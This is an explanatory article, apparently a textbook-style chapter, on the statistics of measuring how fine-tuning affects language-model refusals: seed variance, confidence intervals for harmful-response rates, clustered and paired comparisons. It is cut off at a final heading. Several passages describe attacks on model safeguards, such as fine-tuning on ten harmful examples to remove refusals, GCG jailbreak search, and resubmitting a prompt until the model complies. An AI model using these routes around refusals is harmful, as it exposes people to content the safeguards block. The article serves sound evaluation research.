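# Seed variance, small safety test sets and confidence intervals on skill–safety frontiers

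## Skill–safety frontiers and where noise enters them

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at one job. A company that wants a model for school mathematics or its own help desk usually starts with a chat model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The company then trains that model on its own questions and answers. This often makes the model refuse fewer dangerous requests, and researchers have proposed many methods to prevent that. They commonly compare these methods on a plot with task skill on one axis and safety on the other. The best points a method reaches form its skill–safety frontier. Each point is measured with some random error, so two frontiers can look different even when the methods are equally good.

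### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Each training example pairs a prompt with a target answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the target answers more probable. Formally, it chooses the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises the sum, over all examples, of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ). This objective has no separate term for refusals, so if the examples contain none, nothing in it preserves the model's existing refusals. Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called the adapter.

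*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the damage widely known. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer nearly any harmful instruction. Safety also fell, though by less, after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It starts to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refuses after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 complied with harmful requests at a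 rate at least 10 percentage points higher than the models they started from. Training on Alpaca had this effect in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models. Training on GSM8K mostly did not, except in one model, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

It is only partly clear why harmless data has this effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Cao and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of each original model, and it separated harmful from harmless requests just as well in every fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned models therefore still represent the distinction, even though they refuse less. The content of the data also matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers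 Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Training on these answers left the model much less harmful than training on the originals did.

Fine-tuning can also reduce harmful answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 27% of the test prompts before training on GSM8K and to 8.5% afterwards.

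Most remedies fall into two families, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. One mixes safety examples into the training and penalises the model for getting them wrong, while the other keeps the new weights close to the old ones. SafeLoRA resembles the second family. After LoRA training, it projects weight changes that stray too far from a "safe" direction back onto that direction.

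### From a prompt to a percentage

Safety is usually measured by the harmful-response rate. A tester collects prompts that a safe model should refuse, and the fine-tuned model responds to each one. A judge, nearly always another language model, labels each response as harmful or not. The rate is the percentage of responses labeled harmful, and the safety score is 100% minus that rate.

Laboratories measure harmfulness differently, so the same rate in two papers may reflect quite different behaviour. Cao and colleagues put 288 requests to each model, cut the answers off at 128 tokens (word fragments), and counted those that their judge labelled as compliance rather than refusal, deflection or incoherent text. Qi and colleagues used 330 instructions, had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5, and counted only the 5s towards their harmfulness rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues pooled 1,840 prompts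 from four sources and tried two judges, one for harmful content and the other for compliance. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the compliance rate was generally higher, because a model can answer a nasty question without saying anything harmful.

Skill is easier to score when the task has checkable answers. For GSM8K, a program extracts the final number from each solution and compares it with the correct one.

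### Dominance and the frontier

Each model is a point with a skill score and a safety score. One point dominates another if it has both higher skill and higher safety. Many authors also say a point dominates if it ties on one score and is higher on the other. A method's frontier is the set of its points that no other point of that method dominates. When neither of two points dominates the other, the choice between them depends on how much skill a user would give up for how much safety, which the plot does not show.

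The results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues include all of these cases. Each cell below gives skill, then harmful-response rate, in percent. Science10k is a set of science questions.

| Starting model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
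| Qwen-3-8B, Science10k | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

On the small Llama model, no point dominates another, and each gain in safety comes with some loss of skill. On Qwen and GSM8K, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint dominates plain LoRA. On the same model with Science10k, plain LoRA dominates both SafeLoRA points. Readers who each saw only one of these rows would form firm but quite different opinions of SafeLoRA.

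To draw a frontier, a researcher varies one setting of the method, trains a model at each value, plots the models and removes the dominated ones. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the safety penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 in five steps. They plotted training losses instead of harmful-response rates, and found that more capability came with less safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, varied the share of general-purpose data in the safety training from 10% to 60%, with one separate training round for each of six mixes. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the share of safety examples, and raising it made the models safer and gradually less useful.

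*DataRx* (2026) also varied the amount of safety data during training on GSM8K, and in some cases more of it led to more harmful answers. The paper attributes this to the model overfitting to the few kinds of risk that the safety examples cover. That may well be right, but such an increase can also appear by chance, and it takes several runs at each data mix to tell the two apart.

### Where chance enters

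Some effects are large enough to see without statistics. Cao and colleagues' Llama model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training on instruction-style data and with between 34% and 59% afterward. Differences between remedies tend to be much smaller. In the Qwen and GSM8K row above, SafeLoRA's safety advantage over LoRA at the most accurate checkpoint is about 20 answers out of 1,840, which is small enough that how the figure was obtained matters a great deal.

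Training introduces noise before the model is tested. It shuffles the examples and usually starts the adapter from random numbers, and the seed determines both. Runs that differ only in their seed therefore end with different weights. Cao and colleagues used three seeds for each model and dataset, and harmful compliance differed across them by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 150 small models, a seed that changed only the order of examples in safety training accounted for 19% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse.

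The choice of prompts also adds noise, because no test set contains every harmful request someone might type. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. People want to know the score on the whole pool, but a different draw would have given a different score. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the common safety sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut them to 50 or even 40. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* relied on probes of 16 and 34 items while its recipe was still changing. With 16 items, a single changed answer moves the score by about six percentage points.

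The same checkpoint can also answer the same prompt differently. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and chat products normally pick among them at random, with a "temperature" setting that controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. The overall score still varies, but far less, because many of the label changes cancel out. Fraser and colleagues ran one benchmark five times on the same checkpoints and found that the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

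Most safety tests avoid the problem by always taking the most probable token, called greedy decoding or temperature zero. Some noise remains, and Larsen still saw 5% to 12% of prompts change label, which he attributes to small numerical differences on the graphics processors and to the judge. Greedy decoding also changes what the test measures. Beyer and colleagues object that a model that looks robust under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time when people use it with ordinary sampling.

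Judges also disagree with each other. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of answers. Cao and colleagues asked only whether an answer complied, and agreement was 98.7% on their LoRA models. Random judge errors average out over many prompts, but adding prompts does not remove errors that favour one kind of model over another.

Finally, noise enters through the choice of which checkpoint to report. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for four combinations of LoRA settings, which gave them 20 candidates for every LoRA entry in the table. They reported the most accurate one, and for the safest SafeLoRA entry they took the one with the lowest harmful-response rate. This procedure is sensible and openly stated, but the lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be low partly by luck, so choosing it biases the reported rate downward.

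### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Suppose a laboratory trains the same setting with five seeds and gets harmful-response rates of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14%. The mean is 10%. The standard deviation, which describes how far single values typically lie from the mean, is about 3.2 points. A laboratory that trains only once gets one value from this spread and cannot tell where in the spread it falls.

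The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation that the five-run means would have if the laboratory repeated the whole exercise many times, with five new seeds each time. It is about 1.4 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of single runs because lucky and unlucky runs partly offset one another in each mean.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would produce a range containing the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For a score from many prompts, the interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

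"Repeated" can mean different things in these definitions. The 1.4 points above account for variation across seeds, with the prompts fixed. An interval computed from the prompts of a single run describes how the result would vary if the same checkpoint were tested on other prompts. Either interval can be correct and still be the wrong one for a particular question.

### A safer checkpoint or a safer method

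The claim that one checkpoint is safer than another concerns only those two trained models. A large enough set of prompts with a trustworthy judge can settle it, and a company choosing which of two finished models to ship needs nothing more. The claim that one method gives safer models than another covers all the checkpoints that each method might have produced. Researchers proposing a new method want to make this broader claim, and readers who plan to train their own models need to know whether it is true.

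The confusion is older than chat models. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish a "model" from the "learning approach" that produced it. To test the distinction, they trained the same network 100,000 times for each of seven text-labelling tasks, changing only the random numbers. They then split the runs into two halves, treated the halves as rival approaches, and compared single runs from one with single runs from the other. Because both halves came from the same approach, a standard significance test should have reported a difference in about 5% of cases. It did so in 11% to 34%, depending on the task.

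The test was a valid way to check whether two particular models would still differ on new test data, and often they would. The mistake was to conclude from this that the approaches themselves differ. Those networks were small and are now old, so the percentages may not apply to fine-tuned chat models, but the logic does. Testing two checkpoints on a million harmful prompts would measure their rates almost exactly, but only repeated training runs can show how much those rates vary between seeds.

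In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between an "artifact" and a "procedure". They released 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT so that others could study the procedure. For fine-tuned chat models, Fraser and colleagues distinguish repeatability (testing the same model again) from reproducibility (training it again with a new seed), and note that the cost of computing usually limits researchers to one run. Even results from many seeds support a claim about only one starting model and one task, and the two Qwen rows in the table show that such results may be a poor guide to the next task.

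In a hypothetical example, two methods, A and B, each produce one fine-tuned model from the same starting point. Both models answer the same 400 harmful prompts and 1,000 task questions.

| | Harmful answers | Harmful-response rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 48 of 400 | 12% | 71% |
| Method B | 32 of 400 | 8% | 70% |

Neither point dominates. B looks like a good trade-off, with a third fewer harmful answers and one point less skill, and many papers would print its 8% in bold. Whether B's checkpoint is safer than A's depends on how easily the choice of 400 prompts could produce a gap of 16 answers. Whether B is the safer method also depends on what A and B would have scored with another seed, and each was trained only once.

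## How precise a score from a few hundred harmful prompts is

Even when the checkpoint is fixed, the choice of prompts introduces error into its safety score. With a few hundred prompts, this error is often as large as the gap between two competing methods.

### The standard error of a rate

Let p be the checkpoint's true harmful-response rate, meaning its rate over the whole pool of requests from which the test prompts come. Draw one prompt at random and score the answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The score has mean p. It lies 1 − p away from that mean with probability p, and p away from it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over N prompts has variance Np(1 − p). Turning the total into a rate means dividing by N, which divides the variance by N². The standard error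 is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Testers don't know p, so they use the measured rate instead. In the running example, Method A's model gave harmful answers to 48 of 400 prompts, a rate of 12% with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/400), or 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 8.8% to 15.2%. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve). The central limit theorem justifies using it, since the average of independent scores follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows.

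Because N stands under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

### Rates near zero

This normal interval works worst at low harmful-response rates, which are the rates safety researchers aim for. If a model gives 1 harmful answer to 100 prompts, the interval runs from −1% to 3%, although a rate cannot be negative. If it gives none, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 refusals don't prove that the model never fails.

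The trouble comes from calculating the standard error at the measured rate. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed an interval that avoids this. It contains every true rate p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself. The condition is a quadratic equation in p. For a measured rate r, and with z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

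(r + z²/2N ± z√(r(1 − r)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

The interval's midpoint is roughly the rate the model would have had with two more harmful answers and two more safe ones. The interval is therefore lopsided near the extremes and stays between 0% and 100%. For 1 harmful answer in 100, it runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses the exact probability of each possible count instead of a bell curve. Its upper end is the true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% probability. The lower end is found the same way, using the observed count or a higher one. For a count of 1 in 100, the interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. Its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, is never below 95%. It is usually well above that, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

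The table below gives Wilson intervals, in percent.

| Prompts | Measured rate 1% | Measured rate 10% | Measured rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2–5.4 | 5.5–17.4 | 40.4–59.6 |
| 300 | 0.3–2.9 | 7.1–13.9 | 44.4–55.6 |
| 440 | 0.4–2.4 | 7.5–13.2 | 45.3–54.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.5–1.8 | 8.3–12.0 | 46.9–53.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.8–1.3 | 9.2–10.9 | 48.6–51.4 |

The intervals are widest in percentage points when the measured rate is 50%, but they are widest relative to the rate itself when the rate is low. With 300 prompts, a measured rate of 1% is consistent with true rates that differ by a factor of more than eight, so a paper that reports a drop from 2% to 1% on such a test provides very little evidence that the true rate fell.

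Papers on safety methods often report that a model gave no harmful answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of N safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/N, the rule of three. After 300 prompts without a harmful answer, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A two-sided interval reserves part of its 5% for errors in the other direction, so its upper end is slightly higher, near 3.7/N for Clopper–Pearson and 3.8/N for Wilson. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a filter for attacks on AI agents, applies such an interval to its own best results. The upper limit is 1.2% where the filter let through none of 320 harmful prompts, and 2.1% where it let through none of 176. The paper warns readers not to take its printed 0.0 as a guarantee. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a single harmful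 answer.

### Is the normal interval good enough?

Miller builds his whole method on the normal interval. He recommends it for any test with a large number of questions, on the grounds that the central limit theorem applies there. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, object that many tests are not large. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.)

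A simulation measured how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate. It used 100 true rates drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, and ran 200 tests per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 tests in all. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate in 92.5% of tests. Wilson's interval came close to its stated level even in the small tests, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

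The 2.5-point shortfall in coverage is an average over all true rates, most of which are far from zero. For a safe model the shortfall is much greater. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no harmful answers, in which case the normal interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Across all possible results, its coverage is about 63%. With 300 prompts it is still only about 80%, while Wilson's interval reaches 97%.

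The bootstrap, a popular alternative, does not help here. It redraws the test prompts at random many times, with repeats allowed, and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting scores. If no answer in the original test was harmful, none is harmful in any redrawn test, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and Miller considers them unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated.

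Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They accept that the normal interval works in tests with thousands of questions, and they decline to say how many questions are enough. For method A's 48 in 400, Wilson's interval runs from 9.2% to 15.6% and the normal one from 8.8% to 15.2%, a difference too small to matter. But Wilson's formula takes no extra work, is included in standard software and is far better near zero, so there is no good reason to use the normal interval for a harmful-response rate. Miller's advice about related questions and about comparing two models matters more, and it applies whichever interval is used.

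### The test sets in use

The table shows the sizes of several common public sets of harmful prompts that Beyer and colleagues list, and of SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used. The last column gives the upper end of Wilson's interval for a model that answers none of the prompts harmfully.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Upper limit after zero harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 3.7% |
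| XSTest (harmful part) | 200 | 1.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 0.9% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.7% |
| CoCoNot | 3,528 | 0.1% |

Beyer and colleagues argue that sets of 100 to 500 prompts are too small to compare systems reliably. For example, if a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

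The real case that Beyer and colleagues examine is closer to a skill–safety frontier. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model complied with fewer harmful requests than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless ones, which is a claim of dominance. From the published plot, Beyer and colleagues estimated that o1 handled 274 of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 247. On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the counts were 232 and 222. If the models were equally good, a gap as large as the first would appear by chance in about 0.4% of tests, and one as large as the second in about 12%. The public data therefore supported the claim about harmful requests but not the one about harmless requests. OpenAI's larger internal tests supported the second claim, and Beyer and colleagues accept the overall conclusion, but a reader with only the public sets, which is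 all most researchers have, could not have reached it. Because the plot gave only totals, Beyer and colleagues had to treat the two models' results as unrelated, and a comparison prompt by prompt might have been more decisive.

Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small sets. Attack research takes a lot of computation. With its default settings, GCG, a method for finding prompts that break a model, runs the model 256,000 times. A large effect is visible with 50 prompts, and small sets let poorer laboratories try out ideas. These are fair points about attacks, but they matter less for a test that puts each request to a fine-tuned model once. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs of the model, and judging it takes one call to the judge. Beyer and colleagues point out that cutting a set down also makes more work for the next laboratory, which has to rerun every older method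 on the same unusual subset before it can compare results.

Pooling several sets gives more prompts, but the sets overlap. JailbreakBench shares prompts with AdvBench, and Larsen had to remove near-duplicates before combining AdvBench with HarmBench. Counting a prompt twice narrows the confidence interval without adding information.

All these intervals assume that the prompts are a random draw from some pool, but people wrote or collected them, and each team had its own idea of what counts as harmful. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on five sets of prompts and scored all the answers with the same judging procedure. For a typical model, the unsafe rates on the five sets had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The standard error of a 400-prompt test is at most 2.5 points, so most of that spread comes from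 differences between the sets. When the judging procedure varied as well as the prompts, the ranks of models fine-tuned for a specialist field moved the most, and one finance model shifted by nine places out of 13.

A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the score a model would get on many more prompts of the same kind. It is useful for comparing two models on HarmBench, but almost no help in comparing a HarmBench score in one paper with a StrongREJECT score in another.

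### Prompts that belong together

The formula for the standard error also assumes that prompts are drawn independently, but many sets contain groups of similar prompts. HarmfulQA, one of the larger sets in the list by Beyer and colleagues, has about 20 prompts that ask how to use a subject such as cultural studies for a harmful end. A model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others, so these 20 prompts contain much less information than 20 unrelated ones.

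Miller handles this with the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. For independent prompts the covariances are zero and drop out. For prompts in the same family, or cluster, they stay in:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts that share a cluster. If the model tends to fail on both prompts in a pair or on neither, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If all prompts in a cluster always get the same result, each cluster counts as one observation.

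Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 on three skill tests. The largest factor came from DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage.

If prompts come in clusters of equal size m, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent prompts, where ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories of harm with 10 prompts each. If ρ were 0.1, the variance would be 1.9 times as large, and the 440 prompts would give the same precision as about 230 independent ones. At a measured rate of 10%, the interval would widen from about ±2.8 to ±3.9 points.

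Topic clearly affects refusals. Larsen sorted his 876 prompts into 12 topics by keyword, and the 112 requests for copyrighted text drew compliance 45.9% of the time, more than any other topic. A tester who had happened to collect half as many of these requests would have reported a noticeably safer model.

Clustering by topic is right if the topics themselves are a sample, so that another test might have covered others. If the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench are the complete list of what a tester cares about, and every version of the test would have 10 prompts from each, then differences between categories are not sampling error. The correct standard error then uses only the variation within categories and is smaller than the simple one. Testers should always cluster prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another, because nobody cares about one particular wording for its own sake.

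With few clusters, the clustered formula has the same weakness as the normal interval. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly reached its stated coverage at every sample size. A common alternative is to bootstrap whole clusters, so that each redrawn test includes all of a family's prompts or none. *ShallowDefend* (2026), on defending models in longer conversations, does this for its average over five test sets and gives Wilson intervals for each set separately. Bootstrapping clusters is sensible when there are many of them, but very unreliable with only five or ten families.

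### When the same prompt gets different answers

When a model samples its answers, each prompt has its own probability of drawing a harmful one. Call this xᵢ for prompt i. The variance of a single score then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of xᵢ between prompts + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

The first part is prompt-sampling noise and the second is decoding noise. A Wilson interval computed from one sampled answer per prompt already accounts for both, so a tester should not add a second margin for decoding.

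Suppose a model always answers 5% of the prompts harmfully, answers another 10% harmfully half the time, and never answers the rest harmfully. Its harmful-response rate is 10%, and the total variance per prompt is 0.09, of which decoding contributes 0.025. On 440 prompts, the full standard error is 1.4 points. Repeated tests on the same prompts would give scores with a standard deviation of only about 0.75 points, and the highest and lowest of five such scores would typically differ by a little under two points.

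The five repeats by Fraser and colleagues were of this kind. They used the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperature 0.7, with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 before and after fine-tuning. They concluded that a "lucky" or "unlucky" test could change a researcher's interpretation. In one case, a fine-tuned Llama model was asked for insults about Asian students, and it rebuked the user on one try and wrote the insults on another. The spread was wider after fine-tuning, possibly because training left more prompts that the model was about equally likely to refuse or comply with, and xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is largest at one half. The experiment does not test that explanation.

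If a tester runs 440 prompts five times each, the five answers to one prompt form a cluster. The tester should therefore average the answers to each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 440 averages, rather than put N = 2,200 into the formula. Repeats reduce the part of the variance that comes from decoding, but not the part that comes from the prompts. In the example above, even endless repeats would cut the standard error by only about 15%. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on making a text generator's output safer, follows this rule by keeping all the answers to a prompt together in its bootstrap, and it reports the variation between repeats separately.

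Larsen sampled each prompt five times at each temperature and took the most frequent label as the reference. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the reference for 98.7% of prompts under greedy decoding and for 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the label changes occurred because he used three labels. When he merged partial answers with refusals, the average share of prompts that changed label over all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

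For an attacker, whether a model switches between refusing and complying with the same prompt matters more than its overall score. Among cases where a model complied at least once in 20 tries, Larsen calculated that the median expected number of tries an attacker would need was two. A model that refuses the first time and complies the second counts as safe in a test with one answer per prompt, although anyone can resubmit the prompt.

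Greedy decoding removes most of the decoding noise, but does so by forcing nearly every xᵢ to 0 or 1. In a simplified case, 100 prompts each have a 30% chance of a harmful answer when the model samples. If refusal is always the more probable response, greedy decoding gives a rate of 0%, while users would see 30%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and shows that doing so can increase the error. In his example, the success probabilities of yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and greedy decoding turns each question into a certain success or a certain failure. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated sampling cannot reduce.

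The effect of decoding temperature on harmfulness seems to depend on the model. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were on average more harmful at temperature 0.7 than under greedy decoding, but found no clear difference for the Mistral models. A greedy score takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and is fine for comparing two checkpoints under greedy decoding.

The intervals for proportions also work for a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) samples many answers to one prompt and puts a Clopper–Pearson interval around its probability of a harmful answer. The lower end is usually zero because well-trained models rarely produce harmful answers. The upper end falls slowly and is still about 17% after 20 refusals in a row.

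### Comparing A and B prompt by prompt

In the running example, method A's model gave 48 harmful answers to 400 prompts and method B's gave 32. The Wilson intervals, 9.2–15.6% for A and 5.7–11.1% for B, overlap. Overlap is a poor test of whether the two models differ measurably, so the difference between their harmful-answer rates needs its own interval.

If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two rates' variances. The standard error of the difference would then be √(0.0162² + 0.0136²), or 2.1 points, and the interval for the 4-point gap would run from about −0.1 to 8.1 points, which just includes zero.

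Both models answered the same 400 prompts, though, and much of the chance in each score comes from which prompts are in the test. A set with many tricky requests raises both rates. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores prompt by prompt and calculating the standard error from the differences, which cancels the shared part. That requires the answers behind the totals:

| | B harmful | B safe | Total |
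|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| A safe | 14 | 338 | 352 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

On 356 prompts the models got the same result, and the difference is zero. On 30 prompts only A was harmful (+1), and on 14 only B was (−1). The average difference is (30 − 14)/400, or 4 points, as before. With b = 30 and c = 14, its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(44 − 0.64) / 400

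or 1.65 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points and no longer includes zero. Put another way, if the two checkpoints were equally safe, each of the 44 prompts on which they disagree would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would come up only about 2% of the time.

Pairing helps more when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Here the correlation between their results is 0.4, and they disagree on 44 prompts. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only about four prompts and they would disagree on 72, so pairing would not make the comparison more precise. Two papers could therefore report the same 12% and 8% when only one has evidence of a difference. Readers can't tell which from the totals, so researchers should publish the result for each prompt.

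The paired interval here is a normal interval, and Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow in small tests. Its accuracy depends on the number of disagreements. The approximation is reasonable with 44 of them, and the coin-toss calculation, which doesn't assume a bell curve, agrees with it. If there were only five or six disagreements, only the coin-toss calculation would be reliable.

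B's checkpoint is therefore probably safer than A's for requests like these, with this judge and decoding, although the true gap could be anything from under one point to seven. The result doesn't support a claim about the methods themselves, because there was only one training run for each.

### The skill axis

Skill scores contain the same kind of error, although it usually gets little attention in papers on safety methods. A's model solved 71% of 1,000 task questions (Wilson interval 68.1–73.7%), and B's solved 70% (67.1–72.8%). The example doesn't include the number of questions on which the models disagreed. If it was only 100, the paired interval for A's one-point lead would run from about −1 to 3 points. More disagreements would make it wider.

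On the plot, A's point lies slightly to the right of B's, so neither dominates the other. But the data are equally consistent with B's checkpoint being the more skilful one, and since it is probably also the safer one, it may dominate A's. An error bar on the safety axis alone would not have shown that possibility. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), which tests a way of making models safer by changing their internal states, applies the same paired bootstrap to its safety results and to its scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and GSM8K.

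Laboratories also shorten skill tests to save money. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) checked how often a small part of a test ranks two models in the same order as the full test. It counted a ranking as reliable if the two agreed at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no selection method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons between 8-billion-parameter models were unreliable. Telling similar models apart often took 250 questions, and at that size choosing questions at random worked about as well as more sophisticated methods. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to be similar, so a frontier with 100 task questions per point may well have its points in the wrong order from left to right.

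## How much safety varies when the same fine-tuning is repeated

Few teams have trained the same model several times and published the safety scores. Of those that have, some report the range, from the lowest run to the highest, and others report the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 2.3 with five. A five-run range will therefore usually be wider than a three-run range, even when the training is equally noisy.

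### Five seeds on harmless data

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score varies when only the seed changes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, in versions that leave out safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds, for five passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint after every pass. They tested all 100 checkpoints on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, once with greedy decoding and once at temperature 0.7.

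Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so one run would have been enough to show that harmless data weakens refusals in these two models. The size of the effect was less certain. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Those 9 points overstate the usual spread, partly because they include some decoding noise from sampling answers at temperature 0.7. On 440 prompts, this noise probably has a standard deviation of about one point, and it cannot have one much above two. The 9 points are also the widest gap among 20 groups of five runs (four combinations with five checkpoints each). If the groups were independent and had the same true standard deviation, the widest gap would be about four standard deviations. Successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other,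 so the multiple is probably a little lower. A typical standard deviation of 2 to 3 points would fit the result.

A spread of that size can hide small effects. The Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than with greedy decoding, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with one seed could have concluded the opposite. Chance may also explain an older disagreement about how long to train, although differences in models and data could explain it too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues saw harmfulness fall slightly between one pass through the data and five, while Lyu and colleagues saw it tend to rise. In the five-seed averages, it rose or stayed level with more training.

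However, GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning, whose effect an outsider cannot separate from that of the data.

### What 19% of the variance amounts to

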